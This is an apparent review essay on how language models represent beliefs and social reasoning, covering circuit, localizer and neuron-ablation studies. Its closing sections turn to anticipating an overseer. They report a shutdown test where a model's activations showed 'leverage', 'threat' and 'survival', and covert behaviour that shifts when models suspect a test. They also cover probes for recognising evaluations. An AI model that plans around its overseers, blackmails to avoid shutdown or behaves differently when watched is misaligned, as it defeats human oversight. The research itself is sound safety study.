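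*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, tested the overlap by adapting the false-photograph control to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Sahin used matched prompts that varied what a person believes, the true state of the world and the correct answer. Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that tracks whether an earlier representation of the scene still matches the current state. These heads influenced the answer whether the earlier representation was a person's belief or a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer word. Sahin concludes that the model may solve classic false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation is out of date.

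This is the most direct evidence so far that the two tasks share parts, and it matches the results from the patients who failed the photograph task whenever they failed the belief task. But it comes from one student project on one model, and even if some heads serve both tasks, others may serve only beliefs. In people, the right temporo-parietal junction seems to serve only beliefs.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where a model separates belief from fact. Their models read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then completed a statement about Anna or about the cup. They found a small subspace, which they call a slot, that holds the colour without marking it as believed or real. Editing a slot identified with questions about belief also changed answers about reality, with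 89 to 95 percent of the effect carrying over.

The model separates belief from reality elsewhere, where it processes the question. A second subspace there, the router, determines whether the model reads out the believed or the real colour. Replacing the router state in a question about Anna's belief with one from another story made the model give the real colour from Anna's story, not a colour from the other story. Reality has its own router, nearly independent of the one for belief. The pattern held in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with about seven billion parameters. The slot also worked much the same whether the text stated the belief or the model had to infer it from what the character saw. In the base models, which have no instruction tuning, a subspace trained on one kind of belief controlled the other at 74 to 97 percent of its usual strength.

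Of the four possibilities for Maya's key, this best fits general parts with a small specific remainder, the router for belief. Even the router may not be specific to minds. Steele and colleagues report that a companion paper finds the same arrangement of slot and router for counterfactual, fictional and temporal contexts. If one router serves them all, it would handle both a question about Maya's belief and one about the noon backup. But the researchers also have preliminary evidence that beliefs about beliefs use a separate router. Their materials were narrow, mostly a few sentence templates about colours, and they did not ask the models to predict what anyone would do.

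### The parameters that matter most for belief stories

Instead of following a story through the network, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the individual parameters on which theory-of-mind answers most depend. They ran models on stories about false beliefs, together with versions in which the character knows the truth, and measured how strongly each parameter affected the error on the last token. For parameter θ_i the measure is

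F_i = (1/n) Σ_j (∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i)²

where ℓ_j is the error on story j and n is the number of stories. This is an estimate of the Fisher information for that parameter. Near the end of training, small changes to a parameter in either direction have almost no first-order effect on the average error. The damage from a change then depends mainly on how sharply the error curves, which F_i approximates. A high value marks a parameter that the model can't easily afford to have changed.

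When Wu and colleagues altered the highest-scoring parameters, the models became worse at both theory of mind and predicting ordinary text. The researchers therefore computed the same measure on C4, a large collection of web pages, and excluded any parameter that also ranked high there. They set the remaining high-scoring parameters to the average value of the other parameters in the same weight matrix. Altering as little as 0.001 percent of parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with eight billion, significantly lowered theory-of-mind scores. Altering the same number at random had almost no effect.

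In Llama-3-8B, where the chosen proportion was 0.003 percent, accuracy fell from 66 to 32 percent on false beliefs about a container's contents and from 48 to 20 percent on false beliefs about an object's location. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.14 to 7.46, a fairly large increase, but in Llama-3.1-8B it rose only from 6.25 to 6.44. The altered models also became worse at repeating passages word for word, especially long ones. Most models lost accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. The losses were larger in subjects such as logical fallacies and moral scenarios than in global facts or high school mathematics, where some scores improved.

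The harm was less specific to false beliefs than the headline result suggests. Scores also fell in 12 of the 14 Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on one of the control stories, in which nobody moves the object and the character's belief is true. Accuracy on false beliefs about contents rose in four of the 14, in one case from 18.5 to 54.5 percent. For each model, Wu and colleagues also tried altering up to 25 different proportions of the parameters and reported the one that most damaged theory of mind, which makes the average effect look larger than if they had chosen a single proportion in advance.

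They traced the damage to rotary position encoding, the method most current models use to represent word order. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between a query and a key depends partly on how far apart their tokens are. Some pairs rotate faster than others. In these models, the strongest activations occur in pairs that rotate at particular speeds, and the sensitive parameters mainly affected those pairs.

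Changing these parameters also disturbed attention sinks. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token when they have nothing useful to retrieve, which makes that token a sink. In one analysis, the changes turned the first token's key away from the queries by nearly three degrees on average, and more than 30 percent of the sinks at layer 10 shifted. Attention that would normally have gone to the first token went to other words or punctuation instead.

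Wu and colleagues found no such pattern in Jamba-1.5-Mini, a model that combines transformer layers with a different kind of layer and does not use rotary encoding. Its average theory-of-mind score rose slightly after the alteration, from 61.8 to 63.4 percent, so a model can handle these stories without the component that was so sensitive in the others. Jamba was also poor at repeating long passages, so the stories don't seem to require precise copying either. But Jamba differs from the other models in more than its position encoding, and we can't tell from one model which difference matters.

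### Shared machinery or a weak point?

A journal version of the study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of its authors work. One of them says in the announcement that models form internal "beliefs" using built-in patterns that track the positions and relationships of words. On this reading, social reasoning depends on the general machinery for handling context, and damaging that machinery harms social reasoning along with copying and comprehension. This would support the composition claim. It also fits the lookback, which matches a query with a key, because the changes that Wu and colleagues made were largest in the weight matrices that produce queries and keys. But the link is only plausible, because an ordering ID marks a word as the first or second of its kind, while rotary encoding represents its distance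 in tokens. Nobody has checked whether the altered parameters disrupt lookbacks.

The method may instead have found a fragile component that almost any demanding task relies on. Attention sinks operate in most layers and heads, whatever the text is about, so disturbing them could harm theory of mind without revealing much about how the model works out beliefs. Subtracting the parameters important to general text may not have ruled this out. Wu and colleagues measured sensitivity to web pages across all tokens, many of which a model can predict from the few words before them, but measured sensitivity to belief stories only at the final token, where the answer depends on the whole passage. Parameters needed for any question about a long passage could therefore survive the subtraction and appear specific to theory of mind.

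The drop on control stories and the rise in some false-belief scores make the fragile component the more likely explanation, but the experiment lacked a comparison that could settle the question. The obvious comparison is to select parameters in the same way from tasks that don't involve minds. One set of tasks should require the model to keep an outdated record separate from the current state, as questions about photographs or the noon backup do. Another should be equally long and difficult but require no such tracking, like arithmetic word problems. Each selection would then be altered in turn and the model tested on all the tasks, including the belief stories. If every selection reduced performance on belief stories by a similar amount, the method would have found a general weak point. If the selection from outdated records reduced it but the one from arithmetic did not, tracking beliefs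 and tracking records would share something more specific than the ability to read a long prompt. If only the selection from belief stories reduced it, the model would have some mechanism specific to minds.

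## Do language models have neurons dedicated to social reasoning?

Prakash and colleagues followed one kind of story through a network. This can reveal how the model reaches an answer, but not how many of the parts involved work only on social tasks. To investigate that, several research groups have given a model many social and non-social tasks, selected the parts that respond most to the social ones, disabled those parts and measured which scores fall. If the model has a dedicated store or a specialised module for social reasoning, disabling it should harm performance on social tasks and little else.

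### The brain localizer applied to networks

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models with the localizer that neuroscientists use to find the language network in people. It found units that responded selectively to language, and ablation confirmed that the models relied on these units for language tasks. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) later used the same approach to study 67 features of English syntax in seven models. They found units that responded consistently to sentences with a given feature, and the models needed these units to handle syntax correctly.

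AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the localizers for the theory-of-mind and multiple demand networks. Some models had units specialised for reasoning or social thinking and others did not, according to EPFL, the Swiss university where three of the four researchers worked.

A "unit" in these localizer studies is one entry in the residual stream as it leaves a layer, not a neuron in a feed-forward module. Setting it to zero deletes everything the layers up to that point have added to that entry. A unit that responds to beliefs may therefore carry a lot of other information, which makes this an imprecise way to look for parts dedicated to social reasoning.

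### A failed attempt with twenty stories

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed up with 11 language models and five models that also accept images. To find theory-of-mind units, they used ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories from a localizer designed for people. They averaged each unit's activation over the tokens of a story and scored the unit by

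t = (x̄_B − x̄_P) / √(s_B²/n_B + s_P²/n_P)

where x̄_B and x̄_P are the unit's average activations for belief and photograph stories, s_B² and s_P² are the variances, and n_B and n_P are the numbers of stories. A high score means that the unit is more active for beliefs, by a margin that is large compared with its variation from story to story. Jamaa and colleagues set the top 1 percent of units to zero and tested the language models on three sets of false-belief questions. For comparison, they did the same with 1 percent of units chosen at random and with the 1 percent that had the lowest scores.

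Disabling the supposed theory-of-mind units hurt theory-of-mind performance no more than disabling the other units. A second localizer selected units by contrasting hard sums (numbers between 100 and 200) with easy ones (numbers between 1 and 20). Disabling these units hurt performance on all three sets of false-belief questions more than disabling the units selected with belief stories.

This is weak evidence that theory of mind depends on machinery for hard reasoning, and so weak support for the composition claim. Disabling the arithmetic units didn't harm mathematics more than disabling random units did, so there is no good evidence that they do arithmetic. The arithmetic localizer also had 100 problems of each kind, so its selection is less noisy than one based on ten stories of each kind.

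Noise alone might explain why the belief stories failed. The procedure always selects the top 1 percent of units, so it will return a full set of "theory-of-mind units" even from a model that has none. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the study, has 32 layers of 4,096 units each, or about 131,000 units. If none of them distinguished beliefs from photographs, about 1,300 would still pass a statistical test at the 1 percent level by chance, as many as the procedure selects.

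The comparison with the lowest-scoring units has another problem. Jamaa and colleagues describe these units as the least involved in the task, but the lowest t values are negative, which means these units respond more to photographs than to beliefs. If a model uses much the same machinery for outdated photographs and outdated beliefs, disabling these units should also lower false-belief scores. The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, and the theory-of-mind units failed that comparison too. On this evidence, the localizer had not found a theory-of-mind module, but one could still exist.

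### More stories, and a test with boxes

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used far more material to test whether models rely on the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. They first compared the test scores of 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models that did well on theory of mind also tended to do well on pragmatics (r = 0.68). After allowing for a model's size and whether it had been fine-tuned, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on two general language tests did. This is weak evidence of shared parts, because a model with better general reasoning might do better on both, and the comparison didn't control for that.

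For the ablations, which tested the question more directly, Tsvilodub and colleagues prepared four localizers based on published brain imaging studies and used GPT-5 to write 100 new stories or questions for each condition. One localizer used economic games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and Ben angrily turns it down. The target question asks what Ben believes about the offer, and the control question asks how much money he ends up with. Both questions use the same story, so a difference in activation can't come from its characters or setting.

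In each of 20 models, they set to zero the units that best distinguished target from control questions, up to 1 percent of the total. For comparison, they disabled an equal number of control units, whose responses to the two kinds of question differed least. These are a better control than the lowest-scoring units that Jamaa and colleagues used. On average, disabling the theory-of-mind units harmed both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than disabling the control units did. Model size made no credible difference.

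Disabling the units that the localizers picked out lowered theory-of-mind scores only slightly more than disabling control units did. In the regression that Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted to the scores, the total loss was 0.25, of which 0.06 was beyond the loss from disabling control units. If these numbers are on the log-odds scale that such regressions normally use, a model that scored 70 percent would lose about five percentage points, and disabling control units would account for about four of them. These are averages, and the results differed greatly between localizers.

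| Questions used to select the units | Harm to theory of mind | Harm beyond that of control units | Harm to language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What players in economic games believe, against how the games turn out | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| False beliefs and desires, against photographs, descriptions and mechanical events | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| All four localizers together | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
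| Deliberate harm to someone else, against accidents | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Irony and deceit, against literal and meaningless remarks | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

All the losses in theory of mind are credibly above zero, but only the games and false-belief localizers found units that mattered credibly more than the controls. The localizer for irony and deceit should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call its failure puzzling. The games localizer had by far the largest effect, but it was also the only one to cause a credible loss on the language tests, so it may have found units that handle something other than beliefs. In the example about Nora and Ben, the options are clauses for the belief question and sums of money for the outcome question, so some of the selected units may simply prepare the model to answer in words.

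Averaged over all the localizers, the ablations caused no credible loss on the language tests. This suggests that the damage was selective, but the estimate is imprecise because only two datasets measured language. The loss in pragmatics was not credibly larger than the loss in language, although Tsvilodub and colleagues had predicted it would be.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of the models on analogies and on a task with no people in it, which lists the contents of several boxes and asks the model to complete a statement about one of them. Disabling the units located using false-belief tasks or games lowered performance on the box task about as much as on the social tasks. With most of the localizers, performance fell most on the box task. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent. They conclude that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on mechanisms for tracking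 entities.

This fits the evidence that models find a character's belief and the contents of a box by similar steps. The researchers also disabled the same units and saw both abilities decline, a test that most of the circuit studies lacked. But the box task may have declined only because almost any damage disrupts retrieving one item from a list of near-identical boxes, as seemed true of some of the tasks Wu and colleagues used. Zeroing a unit also deletes whatever the earlier layers put there, so two abilities can decline together without sharing any neurons.

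### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The strongest evidence for specialisation comes from Han and colleagues, who examined neurons in the feed-forward modules of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks cover language (8), formal reasoning (20), reasoning about physical objects (9) and social reasoning (9). Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, changing "won" to "lost" in "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?" changes the answer from joyful to sad.

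For each neuron i, they used a method called attribution patching to calculate

Aᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) · ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation on the original problem and zᵢ′ is its activation on the altered one. L is the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one, measured as the difference between the scores it gives them. The derivative measures how much that preference changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. The product estimates how much the preference would change if the neuron's activation on the original problem were replaced with its activation on the altered one. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two problems and the difference affects the answer. This approximation covers all the neurons at once, whereas checking millions of them one at a time would take very long.

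Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. To measure the overlap between two tasks, they divided the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. This means that two tasks in the same domain share nearly a quarter of their selected neurons on average, and two tasks from different domains share about 6 percent. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone came close to recovering the four domains.

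The overlap between different domains is low but still far above chance, since two random selections of this size would share only about 0.1 percent of their neurons. Tasks as different as arithmetic and judging emotions therefore share some of the neurons that matter most to each.

To check that the neurons matter, Han and colleagues disabled those selected for one task and tested the model on the other 45. Instead of setting the neurons' activations to zero, they replaced them with the activations that the altered version of the test problem would have produced, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

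| Domain | Loss on its other tasks | Loss on tasks in other domains | Loss when other domains' neurons are disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The headline figure depends heavily on formal reasoning. The 20 tasks in this domain account for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks from the same domain, and many of them are closely related, such as the same sums written in digits and in words. Disabling neurons for one social task lowers scores on the other social tasks by only 7.9 points, compared with 2.0 points on tasks in other domains. With nine social tasks, that difference narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.074). Disabling neurons for tasks in other domains lowers scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half the drop from disabling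 social neurons. The difference between 7.9 and 3.7 points is further from significance (p = 0.146).

Social reasoning is also the most mixed of the domains. Its tasks cover emotions, beliefs and desires, who is helping or bossing whom, and whether an act is moral or appropriate. Neurons that separate joy from sadness would not obviously help to tell a boss from a subordinate. The small losses are evidence against a single module that all nine tasks depend on, but each task could still have specialised neurons of its own. Han and colleagues left out the effect of disabling a task's own neurons, because the way those neurons were selected makes harm to that task almost certain.

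Removing the neurons' signal without adding a misleading one caused much smaller losses. In Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons for one social task to zero lowered scores on the other social tasks by only 1.5 points, and replacing their activations with average values lowered them by 1.9. Either method lowered scores in other domains by 0.6 points. The difference between social tasks and other domains was statistically significant in this model, so the neurons are somewhat selective, but deleting them would leave almost all of the model's social ability in place.

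When Han and colleagues disabled a larger share of neurons in the same model, again using the misleading activations, performance fell further on both related and unrelated tasks. Averaged over all four domains, disabling 0.05 percent of neurons lowered performance by 15.0 points on related tasks and 1.2 points on unrelated ones. Disabling 5 percent lowered it by 43.0 points on related tasks and 16.6 points on unrelated ones. The highest-scoring neurons are thus fairly specialised, and those further down the ranking are much less so.

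### Reasoning or vocabulary?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use the same words. Social problems mention people and feelings, and physical problems mention objects and materials. A model could use different neurons for the two because their subjects differ, without having separate machinery for reasoning about them.

Han and colleagues answered this objection in part by running the same analysis on GPT-2, an early model with only 124 million parameters. GPT-2 handled the language tasks but did far worse than chance on the others, mostly because it gave the same answer to both problems in a pair. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The texts and the method therefore do not produce the separation seen in the larger models in every model. This control is less decisive than it looks, because GPT-2 probably also represents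 word meanings more crudely than a model several hundred times its size.

Han and colleagues also measured how similar the tasks' prompts were, using four measures that range from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, grouping tasks by shared neurons scored 0.78, while grouping them by the best similarity measure scored 0.39. When they controlled for similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted a larger overlap in neurons. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures, but only 0.14 with the one that compares whole sentences. Similarity in meaning therefore accounts for a large part of the pattern, but not all of it.

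Neither control accounts for the answers, because Han and colleagues measured similarity only for the prompts. They calculated attribution at the last token before the answer, so a neuron that makes the model more likely to say "sad" than "joyful" could score high on several emotion tasks without helping to infer anyone's emotion. Neurons that favour one number over another could do the same for arithmetic. Some neurons that appear specialised for a kind of reasoning may therefore be specialised for producing particular answers. Researchers could test this by having the model answer social, physical and formal questions with the same two words, such as "yes" and "no", and checking whether the domains still depend on different neurons.

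### Why training might keep tasks apart

If ordinary training does produce separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, Han and colleagues suggest that it does so because separation reduces interference. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require deducing who had the opportunity, guessing who had a motive and working out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the signals could get mixed up. The need to save energy may have shaped the brain, but it can't explain the separation in language models.

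Interference could also affect learning, because an adjustment that improves one skill may worsen another that depends on the same parameters. Neurons that serve only one skill avoid this problem. Han and colleagues cite earlier work on smaller networks that specialised in this way. For example, a network trained to recognise both faces and objects developed a separate part for each, though nobody had designed it to.

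Tsvilodub and colleagues propose a pressure in the opposite direction. A network has limited capacity and can save some of it by using one mechanism for several purposes, so efficient compression might favour sharing. Both pressures probably operate, and neither theory alone is enough to predict which abilities will share parts. Interference should be worst when two computations run at the same time and need the same neurons to do different things, while sharing should be useful when two tasks require the same operation, such as looking up an earlier record. A model might then use the same lookup machinery for beliefs and boxes but separate neurons for emotions and arithmetic. The evidence so far is consistent with that arrangement, but neither group tested its explanation by changing how a model was trained.

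### What comparing two versions leaves out

The attribution formula limits what we can conclude from these results about the composition claim. A neuron that is equally active on both problems in a pair scores zero, because zᵢ − zᵢ′ is zero, however important it is to the model's answer. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2.0 whether Ali won or lost, and the model might give a nonsensical answer without it. That neuron would still rank below one with activations of 2.0 and 0.5 and a derivative of only 0.1, which would score 0.15.

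The comparison therefore misses neurons that work the same way on both problems. In the Ali example, these could include neurons that detect that the question is about a feeling, or that link the second "Ali" to the first. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding by Han and colleagues. The method can still give a high score to a general-purpose neuron if it carries the difference between "won" and "lost" towards the answer. Such neurons may be part of the 6 percent that tasks in different domains share.

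The ablations don't test neurons whose activations are the same in the original and altered problems. Replacing one value with the other does nothing when the two are equal. Han and colleagues also tried zeros and averages, but only on neurons that the formula had already selected. The low overlap between domains therefore shows that models use largely different neurons to tell one answer from another, but not that they use different neurons for the other steps in solving a problem.

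The brain localizer has a similar limitation, since it cancels whatever responds equally to beliefs and photographs. Han and colleagues' method cancels different things, because it compares one social problem with another. None of their 46 tasks includes a question about an outdated photograph or record, so if a neuron handled outdated records of every kind and happened to score high on a social task, they would have counted it as social.

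The study's social tasks were also unlikely to engage such a neuron. Only one is about belief. Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside, and the model must say whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Ali's belief matches the facts in both versions, so the model never has to track the two separately, as it must for Maya's key. The tasks most like tracking a changing record are in the formal domain, where the model follows variables through short computer programs. So the study doesn't test the overlap suggested by the work on boxes and photographs.

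Han and colleagues did not examine attention heads either, and they looked only at the last token. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues described use attention to retrieve information, and the shared mechanism that Sahin found consists of attention heads. Much of this processing happens at earlier tokens. Both sets of results could be right, because a model could retrieve what a character saw with attention heads that it also uses for questions about boxes and photographs, then use more specialised neurons to turn that information into a social judgement. The more of the inference those neurons perform, the closer social reasoning would be to a specialised module fed by general parts, rather than general parts with a small specialised addition.

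This research provides little evidence about strategic competence. In the nine social tasks, the model has to recognise a feeling, a belief, a relationship or a breach of manners, but it never has to choose an action based on how somebody will respond. The economic games come closer, but the model only interprets a move that a player has already made. Neither group had the model decide how much to offer Ben, knowing that he may refuse.

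## What does anticipating and planning around an overseer require?

Preparing a proof for a journal is a harmless example of strategic competence. The referee is an overseer who will check the proof and recommend accepting or rejecting it, and the author wants the referee to be able to see that the proof is correct. This takes roughly five steps, each of which also occurs in tasks without an overseer.

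| Step | What the author does | An ordinary task that needs the same operation |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the goal | Keeps in mind that the proof must be correct and that the referee must be able to follow it | Planning a route to a given address |
| Infer what the referee knows and checks | Guesses that the referee knows the classical theorems but not a recent lemma, and checks every inequality | Explaining a subject to a novice |
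| Predict the response to each draft | Expects the referee to stop at the jump from line 4 to line 5 | Debugging, where a programmer predicts which tests a new version will fail |
| Compare the drafts | Weighs a short draft with one gap against a long one with none | Playing chess, where a player weighs the positions that different moves lead to |
| Choose | Submits the longer draft | Picking a word that suits both the sentence and the rhyme |

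This breakdown makes the composition claim plausible for strategic competence but can't establish it, because two tasks may fit the same description and still use separate mechanisms. For example, a chess program compares positions extremely well but can't compare two drafts of an essay. The tasks also differ in one respect. A test suite gives the same result every time, whereas a referee may misread a correct step or lose patience with a long paper. To predict these reactions, an author has to track what the referee believes at each point in the paper.

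A model that can do all the tasks in the last column would still need two things to anticipate its own overseer. The first is facts about how oversight works, such as whether referees read the appendix. Good reasoning alone won't supply most of them. The second is the habit of noticing that somebody will check its work and treating that as a reason to apply the five steps to its overseer. A mathematician who can foresee every objection a referee will raise may still write private notes without thinking of referees at all. If the composition claim is true of strategic competence, these facts and this habit are the small remainder specific to it.

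### How far ahead do models plan?

There is much less direct evidence about anticipating and planning around an overseer than about belief tracking. For belief tracking, researchers have traced how a model gets from the name in the question to the drink in the answer, and tested each step by swapping internal states. The evidence on strategy comes from experiments on planning a few words ahead, one large study of how models share intermediate conclusions between tasks, and several studies of how models represent being tested. None of these studies traces how a model internally predicts an overseer's response to several options and picks one.

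The best-known result on planning comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets by breaking its activations down into features that each represent a recognisable concept. Features for candidate rhyme words were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word and injected another at the line break, the second line ended differently. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

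Other models do this less reliably. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a strict test for planning: one representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a" beforehand. With couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of open models and could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in all three, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information at that position to write the line. Finding a plan in the activations therefore isn't enough to show that the model follows it.

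Planning a rhyme resembles the first and last of the author's five steps, which are representing a goal and choosing something that serves it. It doesn't involve anyone else's response, so it doesn't test the three steps in between.

### A workspace that many tasks share

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) bears more directly on whether different kinds of reasoning share components. It proposes that Claude models hold the conclusions they are currently reasoning with in a common format that many later components can read. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of how the brain makes information widely available.

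To find this format, they calculated for each layer l

Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t]

where hₗ,t is the residual stream at token t after layer l, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. E is an average over token positions and a thousand prompts. Combining Jₗ with the matrix that turns final vectors into word scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Activity along a direction makes the model more disposed to say that token, now or later. In the middle layers about 25 of these directions are usually active at once, and they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

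Gurnee and colleagues then swapped one direction for another. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" active at the start of the next line and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so this case meets the strict test for planning. In another experiment, the prompt included a record of the model's past choices between A and B and whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" became active accordingly, and swapping them reversed the model's choice. This decision is very simple, but it is closer to the author's last step than a rhyme is.

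They also tested whether one representation serves several operations. They asked the model different questions about France, such as its capital, main language and continent, and made the same exchange of "France" for "China" each time. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer changed as predicted in 76, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchange worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Many operations can therefore use the same representation, though the method fails too often to show that they always do.

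The ablation is the part that matters most for the removal claim. At each token, the researchers deleted the ten most active directions over a range of middle layers, except for words the model was about to say. With the widest range, accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step (such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs) fell almost to zero. Fourteen tests showed a sharp division:

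- Scores barely changed for multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment and judging whether a sentence is acceptable English.
- Scores fell well below those of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for analogies, simple ciphers, summaries, translation, sonnets, trivia questions and multi-step questions.
- Mathematical word problems suffered much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

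In Anthropic's summary, the model kept its fluency, grammar and recall of simple facts but lost its higher cognitive functions. The trivia result doesn't quite fit that summary, because trivia questions mostly test recall of facts. Still, the ablation broadly and fairly systematically impaired tasks that require the model to work something out and then use it.

If predicting an overseer depends on the same workspace, then suppressing the workspace to remove that ability would also remove the model's ability to draw analogies and translate. But none of the fourteen tests measures whether the model can predict what another person will do, so the study doesn't establish that strategic competence would also decline. Specialised circuits could also read from and write to a shared format, so suppressing the workspace might disable many skills even if different circuits produce them.

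Some evidence suggests that strategic assessments appear in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 an established safety test in which an AI assistant discovers that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, words including "leverage", "threat" and "survival" were active. This suggests that the model had represented an opportunity for blackmail in the same format it uses for rhymes and spiders. But the method only lists active words, not the relations between them, so it can't show whether the model had predicted how the executive would react. The researchers also caution that a well-practised strategy might bypass the workspace.

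### Recognising a test

Part of anticipating an overseer is noticing that one is there. Researchers have studied a version of this called evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that a conversation is a test rather than ordinary use.

Training can increase evaluation awareness without anyone intending it. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes tests, run with OpenAI, of whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results. During an experimental OpenAI training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. This awareness also affected behaviour, since adding remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" to a model's written reasoning, or deleting them,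 changed how often it acted covertly.

One would expect the rise from 2 to 20.6 percent if recognising a test were a by-product of better general reasoning, which would support the composition claim. But this kind of training repeatedly grades a model's output, so the model may instead have learned what graded tasks look like, which is specific knowledge about oversight.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It measured how well 37 open models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. AUROC, the measure used, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its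 score by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, and letting models reason at length before answering did not reliably improve their scores. The largest models had 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the strongest systems.

Much of what these models detect is format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separated a benchmark question's format from its purpose, the best score dropped to 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. It recognised tests in benchmark format but also classified ordinary requests in that format as tests.

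Their experiment on behaviour is another reason not to assume that a model which reacts to a test is thinking about its overseer. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests averaged 18.0 percent. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2 percent, and adding that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2 percent. If the models had been behaving well only because they expected a grader, the second message should not have lowered compliance. Perhaps both messages made the request seem more serious.

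### What a single direction shows

Several groups have found a direction in the residual stream that separates tests from ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, did so in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by averaging the activations for each kind of context and subtracting one average from the other:

v = mean(h | test) − mean(h | deployment)

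A new prompt's score is the average product of its activations with v. The best direction reached an AUROC of 0.829, while a classifier that used only the length of the prompt reached 0.584. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) constructed such a direction from only 16 pairs of prompts, each with the same task in two framings. In five of its six models, the direction separated tests from ordinary use best in the middle or later layers.

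The direction holds only the model's conclusion that it is being tested. It doesn't include the steps by which the model read the prompt and reached that conclusion, any prediction of what the tester wants, or the choice of what to do next. Being able to find and remove the direction therefore doesn't show that the model's awareness of being tested is one small, removable thing.

The direction may not even represent testing. Nguyen and colleagues built another direction by contrasting theory-of-mind questions with ordinary chats, and it scored 0.794 on the same test. A direction could reach that score by picking up the style of benchmark questions, without representing anything about an overseer.

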